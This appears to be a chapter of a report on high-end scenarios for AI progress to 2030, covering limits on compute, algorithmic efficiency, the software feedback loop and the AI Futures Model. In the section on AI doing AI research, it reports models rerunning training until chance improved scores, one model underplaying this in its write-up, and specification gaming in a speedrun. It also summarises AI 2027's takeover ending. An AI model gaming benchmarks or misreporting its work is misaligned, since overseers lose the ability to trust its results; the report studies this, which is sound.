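OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) had a total of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts their share of the world's AI compute that year at 20 to 30%, which implies a world total of roughly 12 to 18 million. If the total was 15 million and grows by a factor of 2.5 each year for four and a half years, it will reach about 930 million by July 2030.

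For AI computing power to grow 2.5 times a year, the number of chips must grow by 74% a year if each chip improves by 44% a year, as Epoch assumed in 2024. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced processor capacity in 2025. At that growth rate, they would need 16 times as much capacity by mid-2030. If factories expand by 20% a year, the top of Epoch's range, AI would take about three-quarters of their output. If they expand by 5%, AI would need one and a half times their total output. Growth of 2.5 times a year is therefore near the top of what is possible, and makers of phones and computers would have to give up most of their share. Apple set a precedent for one buyer taking such a large share when it took about 90% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023.

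If one training run gets 26% of the world's chips, as in the 2024 study, it has 240 million H100-equivalents and can reach about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

For power, the scenario assumes that 20 GW of the 30 GW in use at the end of 2025 was in the United States, that flexible use of the grid adds the full 100 GW, and that AI gets all the gas plants now being built. California Globe, citing a January 2026 survey, puts those plants at 29.5 GW. The scenario leaves out the far more numerous plants that the survey lists at earlier stages, because Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* reports a backlog of several years for gas turbines. The total is about 150 GW, 26% of which is 39 GW.

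At New Carlisle in 2026, each H100-equivalent needed about 1.6 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year for four years, this would fall to 0.41 kilowatts. The 39 GW could then run 95 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A run of that size would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than three times the public web. The scenario assumes that video, repeated use of the same text and model-generated data can fill the gap, and that networking will improve. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that moving data between chips starts to limit runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that delays in that movement stop them altogether at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, unless developers can process much more data in each step.

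| Constraint | Largest run in the scenario (FLOP) | Least certain assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 9 × 10²⁹ | Data centres accept planned cuts, and AI gets all the new supply |
| Chips | 2 × 10³⁰ | Factories expand by 20% a year and favour AI |
| Communication delay | 2 × 10³¹ | Developers avoid the slowdown above 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Data | up to 2 × 10³² | Video and generated data are as useful as text |

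Electric power is the tightest limit, and it sets the high-end figure at 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 1,800 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from mid-2025, they would reach this ceiling in early 2030. So the trend could physically continue for three more years, but it would have to slow soon afterwards.

The run would also have to be spread over about 15 sites, each as large as the biggest one now planned. That would be difficult, though Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

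The ceiling depends as much on the assumption that one training run gets 26% of the world's AI compute as on the physical inputs. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 12% of the world's AI compute, and that year it used about half of its compute to serve customers. If it had put the rest into one run, that run would have had about 6% of the world's total. A 6% share lowers the ceiling to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same as Epoch's 2024 figure. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. But a company could reassign its chips within weeks, so a high-end scenario has to allow for the larger share.

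Planners can use such a scenario because long construction times give them warning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Nearly all the factories that will supply a run in mid-2030 must therefore already exist or be under construction. Work on the power plants and data centres must start by about the end of 2027, and analysts can look for signs of it in permits and satellite images. If they find little by then, they can lower the ceiling on computing power.

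### Money, export rules and workarounds

Investors could stop funding new computing power before it reaches the physical ceiling. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for some 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. If the price of computing halves every two years, an H100-equivalent will cost about $12,500 in 2030, and the 95 million in the scenario will cost $1.2 trillion. For comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital spending of $413 billion in 2025, and $600 to $700 billion is projected for 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

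In a 2025 article on lead times, Epoch argued that investors would expand perhaps tenfold at a time, waiting to see what the new models earned before deciding whether to expand again. Each tenfold expansion also takes about a year longer to build than the last. Epoch concluded that the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend suggested. *Slowdown After 2028* likewise argues that funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has a transformative commercial success.

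There was little sign of this slowdown by late 2026. In its article, Epoch assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute would grow 2.2 times a year, but the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Five of the largest data centre owners were on course to be spending more on construction by the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses bring in, so they increasingly depend on lenders. In its study of Anthropic, Epoch still judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. None of this evidence extends to 2030. A planner has good grounds for considering a trillion-dollar run very unlikely, but not for ruling it out.

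Governments can also change the limit on AI computing power. In November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Such a rule lowers the limit for Chinese companies but may raise it for American ones. After earlier US controls cut off sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, four American chip designers took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. Planners therefore have to specify whose training run a compute scenario describes. The rule also took effect much faster than anyone can build a factory, so planners would get less warning of a policy change than of a change in supply.

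Finally, companies have found ways around constraints that looked firm. TSMC eased the packaging shortage in about a year. xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. The scenario already includes one workaround, flexible use of the grid. Without it, AI in the United States would have about 50 GW, and the ceiling would be 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a third as high.

Even with unlimited electricity, the largest training run would grow only about 2.5 times, to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because chip supply would then limit it. To go much further, companies would need more chip factories, which they could hardly finish by 2030 unless they had already begun building them. Better algorithms could still raise effective compute above these figures without new construction.

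## How fast algorithms could improve if AI does the research

A company can copy a better algorithm instantly and use it without building a new factory, so planners can learn little from construction times about how fast algorithms could improve. Researchers instead start by comparing how much compute developers needed in different years to train models that perform equally well.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a formula to more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the benefit of larger training runs from that of newer methods. The compute required for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, but growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

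A halving every eight months means that algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year (2^(12/8)), with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The imagined regulator's testing programme fails when algorithms improve more than 2.5-fold a year. Because that threshold lies within the interval, the regulator could not tell from these data whether the programme would have kept up even with past progress.

### Newer estimates

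Later estimates vary more widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that found gains of about sixfold a year for modern models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

This range matters to a government that regulates AI by the size of training runs. Suppose a law covers every run above 10²⁶ FLOP. To catch equally capable models four years later, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, and to 8 × 10²² if it grew sixfold. If it grew sixtyfold, the threshold would be 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a single H100 chip could complete a run of that size in under four hours.

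Other recent work gives algorithms a smaller role. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. It also finds that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A planner who relies on published methods may therefore miss much of what the best company already knows.

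### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions that produced the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because they overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

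They found most of the missing gain by comparing models of different sizes. Before 2017 the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, which nearly all developers now use, processes many pieces at once. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of performance and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage.

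An invented example shows why such an advantage grows with scale. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to compute^(−0.08) for the old algorithm and compute^(−0.10) for the new one, and the two are equally good at some small scale. To match the new algorithm at *n* times that scale, the old one needs *n*^(0.10/0.08) = *n*^1.25 times the starting compute, so the new algorithm is *n*^0.25 times as efficient. Without any further invention, it is 10 times as efficient at 10,000 times the starting scale and 100 times as efficient at 100 million times.

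The second large gain, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.7, came from a new way of dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Including the remaining improvements, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes produced 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

The figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Their study also stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it leaves out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although these models cost more to run.

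If this account is right, a rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline algorithm. One example is a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

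Scale dependence also affects how far extremes occur together, a question van de Wal and colleagues faced with the ice sheets. If the best algorithms help only in very large training runs, rapid growth in compute and rapid growth in efficiency will tend to occur together, and a shortage of electricity would slow both. Legislators could lower their threshold for small training runs more slowly, because algorithms have improved less at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than chips gained in the same time.

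### The feedback loop

These rates come from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI did it instead, each improvement in algorithms would add to the research effort behind the next one. This is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms without more hardware.

Let *S* be the level of software and *R* the research effort. A common model of research gives the growth rate of *S* as

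growth rate = *c* × *R*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*).

The constant *c* sets the units. The exponent *a* measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, and it is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better.

On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Putting this into the formula gives

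growth rate = constant × *S*^(*a* − *b*).

Software's doubling time is inversely proportional to this rate, so each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up when *a*/*b* exceeds 1.

With *b* = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.93, times as long as the one before if *a* = 0.6, and 1.07 times as long if *a* = 0.4. The table gives the running total of these times, with the length of the first doubling as the unit. The last column is for research done by a fixed number of people.

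| Improvement in software | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 | Fixed effort, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 13.9 | 75 |
| About 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 11.2 | 41.8 | 2,470 |

In the first case, the times shrink so quickly that, under the formula, software would become infinitely good after about 15 units. That cannot happen, so the formula must fail before then. The loop also matters when *a*/*b* is below 1. A thousandfold improvement then takes less than twice as long as in the accelerating case, and less than a fifth as long as with fixed effort. If the first doubling took a month, a planner would have about seven months before a thousandfold improvement in the accelerating case, and about fourteen when *a*/*b* is below 1.

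### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate values for a model of this kind for Forethought. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company's compute then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

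Their median estimate of *a*/*b* is 1.2, just above the point at which progress accelerates. They reached it in six steps.

| Step | Estimate of *a*/*b* |
|---|---|
| Compare gains in computer vision with the growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| Count the higher capability that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after pre-training | 4 |
| Allow for compute for experiments that no longer grows | 3 |
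| Allow for the lack of new, larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy improvements running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first number comes directly from data on research and its results, and those data concern image recognition. The second step doubles the estimate, though the evidence for it ranged from 1.7 in small machine learning experiments to 2.5 in studies of human productivity. Without that step, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow after its initial jump. Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

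The simulation also requires an estimate of the initial jump in the speed of software progress. Five AI researchers gave survey answers that implied progress would become about 10 times as fast when they were asked directly, and 28 times as fast when they were asked about each source of the gain separately. Other methods gave different results, and the simulation uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. It also assumes that algorithms could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Forethought's own estimate of this had a midpoint of 12. As software nears the limit, the simulation reduces *a*/*b* until progress stops.

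In the simulations, the loop had about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace from compute and software combined, with software assumed to supply half. An eightfold jump in the pace of software progress that neither grew nor faded would therefore deliver four years of progress in one. So the 60% figure depends heavily on the size of the jump, and less on whether progress accelerates afterwards.

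Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They note that weaker AI may already have found the easy improvements before the simulation starts, though a version with a gradual build-up gave similar results. One of them agreed in the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the true uncertainty about the limits of software is far wider than their range. A wider range would raise the chance of very large jumps in capability.

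### Can researchers replace experiments?

The main objection to these forecasts is that AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. A company with 900 times as much research labour but no more chips might produce far more proposals than it could test. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new model, and concluded that workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop.

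Economists describe such a bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity near zero, because a firm with ten cars gains nothing from a hundred drivers on the same shift. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula, research effort is

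*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The table shows what happens if labour grows 900-fold while compute stays the same and the two have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
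| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2.58 | about 300-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding another million AI researchers would at most double effort from its starting level. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, at which more labour always helps, but each doubling of effort takes more labour than the last.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case implies for the loop. If σ is above 1, AI labour eventually makes up for the fixed compute, and the test is still whether *a* exceeds *b*. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if *b* is negative, meaning that better software makes the next improvement easier to find. They consider this implausible because, if that were so, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

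They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when pay rises relative to the price of compute, then compute and labour must be good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in the relative price of labour went with about 2.6% more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, for the same companies and years, was −0.10. They had first treated compute as the input researchers need, but this time they used the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour achieves nothing without experiments.

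Suppose that wages double, the price of a FLOP falls to a quarter and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. Compute is now eight times cheaper relative to labour. But an experiment as large as the leading model costs 25 times as much as before, which makes it 12.5 times more expensive relative to labour. If the company then spends a larger share of its budget on compute, it is switching to the cheaper input according to the first version of the model, but paying more for an input it cannot do without according to the second.

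The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research.

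The history of the transformer partly supports the version with large experiments. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models, so a company that tested it only at that scale could have underrated it. Better researchers might, however, learn to predict large-scale results from small tests. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, but an AI that surpassed people at it would ease the bottleneck.

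A shortage of compute can also limit the use of an algorithm that has already been discovered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if a company has enough training compute to exploit them. The gains from a leap in algorithms would then have to wait for new data centres, so the physical limits on construction would again limit capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) discusses milder forms of scale dependence, in which a new algorithm may add more capability to a large training run than to a small one. The extreme case fits poorly with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute.

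### AI doing AI research in 2026

The feedback formula also assumes that AI can do all of the research. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by giving two models a research problem that people had recently solved (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way of improving a language model after pre-training. Neither had internet access or had seen the human solution, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

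OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous reading, but the model's method slowed training and seems to have copied older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method did not raise performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing.

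The training data of two newer models probably included the human paper, but the models still fell short of its result, so the difficulty was in carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers a single invention, and a human team given the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to find something as good. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

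AI does much better when it can measure its own success. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 set a new record for the fastest training of a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. The model also exploited gaps in the rules. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that performance on such tasks is weak evidence of how well AI can do research with an unclear goal. In its two case studies, agents completed all the engineering for unpublished research projects, but the original researchers rejected the results.

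Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated closely with staff in more than 90% of the work. People were still involved in every area Anthropic measured.

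Anthropic based the estimate on internal messages and documents. No standard method exists for measuring this, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's concern about using AI to assess work that AI produced. Other companies have not published comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic is typical.

The share of the work that AI does is also different from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99% 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this difficulty, in which cheaper AI adds workers for the tasks that AI can already do, but only more capable AI reduces the share that people must still do. The simple feedback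 formula, in which research effort doubles whenever software does, is a fair description only once hardly any human tasks remain.

Estimates of the actual gain in speed were much smaller than the loop would require. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast. Claude's share of the work rose sharply in the following months. METR later measured an acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that AI was speeding up research well before it could do all of it.

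### A presumed limit that failed

A planner might hope for a firmer ceiling from theory, like the one Landauer's result gives for chips. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a well-known candidate for one kind of problem, 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, any method that always answers correctly must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many researchers used this hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard too.

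In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, described that month how a computer checked the proof and researchers posted simpler versions within days. The result does not make language models cheaper to train. But the hypothesis had been supported largely by the failure of everyone who had looked for a faster method, and estimates of how much learning algorithms can improve have weaker support than that.

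The refutation also doesn't show that AI can manage AI research alone. A computer can check a proof, but testing a new training method takes expensive trials. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written before the refutation, warns that even a discovery made from a generic prompt may have relied on human expertise to choose the problem, train the model and verify the solution.

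### How far a high-end scenario can go

The software feedback loop does not meet the standard that van de Wal and colleagues set for their high-end sea level estimate. Its mechanism is clear, but its size depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. The table shows how much efficiency would improve in one year if research sped up by the amounts in Davidson and Houlden's range and stayed at that pace.

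| Speed of software progress | If the normal gain is 2.8-fold a year | If the normal gain is 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.8 | 6 |
| 2 times normal | 8 | 36 |
| 8 times normal | 4,100 | 1.7 million |
| 32 times normal | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The largest figure exceeds even the 16 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden allow for, so progress would have to stop before reaching it. The others fit within that limit. For compute, by contrast, dropping the most doubtful assumption about electricity changed the 2030 ceiling by a factor of three.

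A scenario without the loop is only slightly easier to quantify. If efficiency grew sixfold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it would improve about 1,300-fold. A planner can defend that figure as a continuation of one measured trend but not as a maximum, because some published estimates of the past rate are ten times as high.

Planners can still write the loop as a storyline without specifying how much algorithms improve in total. In this storyline, AI first takes over nearly all research tasks, including choosing what to study. Its extra labour then produces more progress even though compute for experiments grows slowly. AI adds researchers at least as fast as improvements become harder to find, and the new algorithms work on the chips companies already have. A company could test the second step by giving some research teams many more AI agents but no more chips, and comparing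 their results with those of other teams.

If tests showed that extra AI agents add almost nothing without extra chips, compute limits would again be a useful guide to how fast algorithms could improve at the high end. Until someone runs those tests, a plan that depends on slow algorithmic progress needs a fallback. It also needs triggers based on early signs of acceleration, because Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while a large data centre takes two to three years to build.

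## The AI Futures Model: probabilities for dates

Some forecasters quantify the software feedback loop. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses assumptions about compute, research staff and AI skills to estimate probabilities for the dates when AI might take over its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo's group released the model in December 2025, eight months after describing the same events in a scenario.

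### The scenario that came first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a leading AI company that automates all its programming and then, during 2027, develops superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task. In one ending, the company slows down. In the other, it races ahead, and by the mid-2030s AI has killed everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres.

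*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then the draft was thrown away and the process repeated. It was meant to predict the future accurately, whereas H++ was meant only to show how high the sea could plausibly rise. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says they made the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Details give readers something definite to dispute, but each one makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11% chance of happening.

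When the authors began writing, the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median. By the time they published it, his median for AI that can do almost everything people can had moved to 2028, and Lifland's median for superhuman coders was 2030. They kept 2027 because they still thought it was the most likely single year.

The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029, and 46% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. AI 2027 has carried a note about this on its website since November 2025, after many readers had taken 2027 as the median forecast.

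Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to the AI 2027 scenario in a May 2025 interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian story. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he accepted that events could conceivably go that way but thought it far likelier that they would not. Any detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written, even if its dates turn out to be right.

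Other critics disputed the dates themselves. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had contributed to the project, published their disagreement on the same day as the scenario (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025, *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*). According to a later FutureSearch review that Longterm Wiki reproduces, they expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Antena 3 quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, as objecting that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with real-world complexity.

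### Three stages

The new model first estimates when AI could replace all the coders at an AI company, a milestone the group calls the automated coder. It extends METR's trend in time horizons until the horizon reaches the length at which the forecaster guesses human coders will no longer be needed. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers.

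The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *g* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*d* × (*g*ⁿ − 1) / (*g* − 1) months,

or simply *n* × *d* if *g* is 1. Twelve doublings would take a horizon of an hour and a half to about 6,000 hours, or three working years. The table shows how long that takes if the first doubling takes four months.

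| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 29 months |
| The same | 48 months |
| 10% longer | 86 months |

In the first row, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The group thinks something like this is reasonable, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. The actual model relates the horizon to effective compute rather than months, so faster progress in compute or algorithms also brings the date forward.

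After coding, the model covers what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Lifland's median guess was that the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a typical researcher. The model estimates when AI will match the best human researcher's taste and so make all other human researchers obsolete, a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. The wait is shorter if AI already has good taste when it takes over the coding, and longer if a shortage of compute for experiments slows the project.

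From that point AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. Whether progress speeds up depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves compared with how fast new ideas become harder to find, as in the feedback-loop formula. With Lifland's median parameters, taste improves slightly too slowly, so each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if nothing else changed. But the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations. Slower doublings do not necessarily stop progress, because compute also keeps growing in the model. In some runs superintelligence arrives within months of the superhuman researcher, and in others the intelligence explosion stalls until companies build more data centres.

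### Data, guesses and sampling

To get a distribution, the forecaster gives a range of values for each parameter and says how likely each value is. The computer draws one value for each parameter, works out the resulting history and records when each milestone occurs, then repeats this many times. If the automated coder arrives by the end of 2030 in 400 of 1,000 histories, the model's estimate of that probability is 40%.

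RAND's researchers also drew random combinations of inputs for the water agency, but used them to look for the conditions under which a plan fails. The AI Futures Project treats the share of runs with a given outcome as the probability of that outcome. This is legitimate if the input ranges express the forecaster's beliefs, but the probability is then only as good as those beliefs.

The group admits that only some of the parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

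| Parameter | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Recent growth of the time horizon | METR's measurements |
| How fast research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Future growth of compute and staff | Projections |
| Whether horizon doublings get easier | Theoretical argument and judgement |
| Horizon needed to replace human coders | Guess |

Kokotajlo wondered in December whether replacing coders would require an 80% time horizon of one month or one of 100 years. The longer horizon is just over ten doublings beyond the shorter one. At four months per doubling, requiring it would delay the predicted date by nearly three and a half years.

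He also doubted some of METR's measurements. The people METR timed on long tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a model that improves at some tasks and gets no worse at the rest can get a shorter horizon.

### The forecasts of December 2025

With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. In his own forecast, he moved the median to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and partly because the model does not treat a shortage of training data as a separate limit. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His final 10th percentile was mid-2027.

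The middle 80% of this distribution spans more than 57 years, 23 of which come from an adjustment Lifland made by hand. He had a reason to trust such adjustments, because by December 2025 he thought his own earlier forecast of superhuman coders in 2030 looked better than the December 2028 date from the group's April 2025 model.

Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff forecast in the other direction, making it faster. The model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of the automated coder, and a 43% chance that it would come within three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60%. He thought that AI would also speed up chip design and production, and that companies with plenty of AI labour would turn to research that needs less compute. The model leaves out both effects. He thought that other errors in the model probably made takeoff look too fast, but that these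 omissions mattered more.

The model links early arrival with fast takeoff. Among all of Lifland's runs, 17% had doublings that sped up at least as sharply as the group had assumed for *AI 2027*. Among the runs in which superhuman coders arrived in 2027, the share was 35%. The chance of both an automated coder by mid-2027 and superintelligence within another year is therefore higher than the 3% found by multiplying their separate probabilities of 10% and 30%. Planners who have little time to prepare would also tend to have little time to react. Kokotajlo was not sure about this link. He thought a late takeoff might be very fast because so much compute would have piled up by then.

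Kokotajlo kept the model's median, which for his parameters was late 2029, but made both tails fatter. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that general AI would still not exist in 2050.

### Why the dates moved later

With all parameters at their median values, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted superhuman coders in January 2027 if successive horizon doublings got easier, or in September 2028 if not. The new model predicted them in December 2031, three to five years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference.

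| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

Most of the five-year delay came from improvements to the forecasting model, and little of it came from new evidence about AI progress. The clearest such evidence, that time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected, accounts for 0.6 years of the delay.

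The largest correction fixed two errors. First, the old model unintentionally left out diminishing returns in this stage, so that if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast for ever. Second, a bug in how the model filled in AI's contribution between the present and the arrival of superhuman coders made AI look too helpful too early.

The press reported the revision as a change in the outlook for AI. Marcus announced that the scenario had been postponed and wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled by it. In a post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the group complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had made the shift look larger than it was by comparing the group's old most likely year with its new medians. Kokotajlo said that his dates had been later than 2027 when the scenario came out and were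 now a little later still.

### A model with eight parameters

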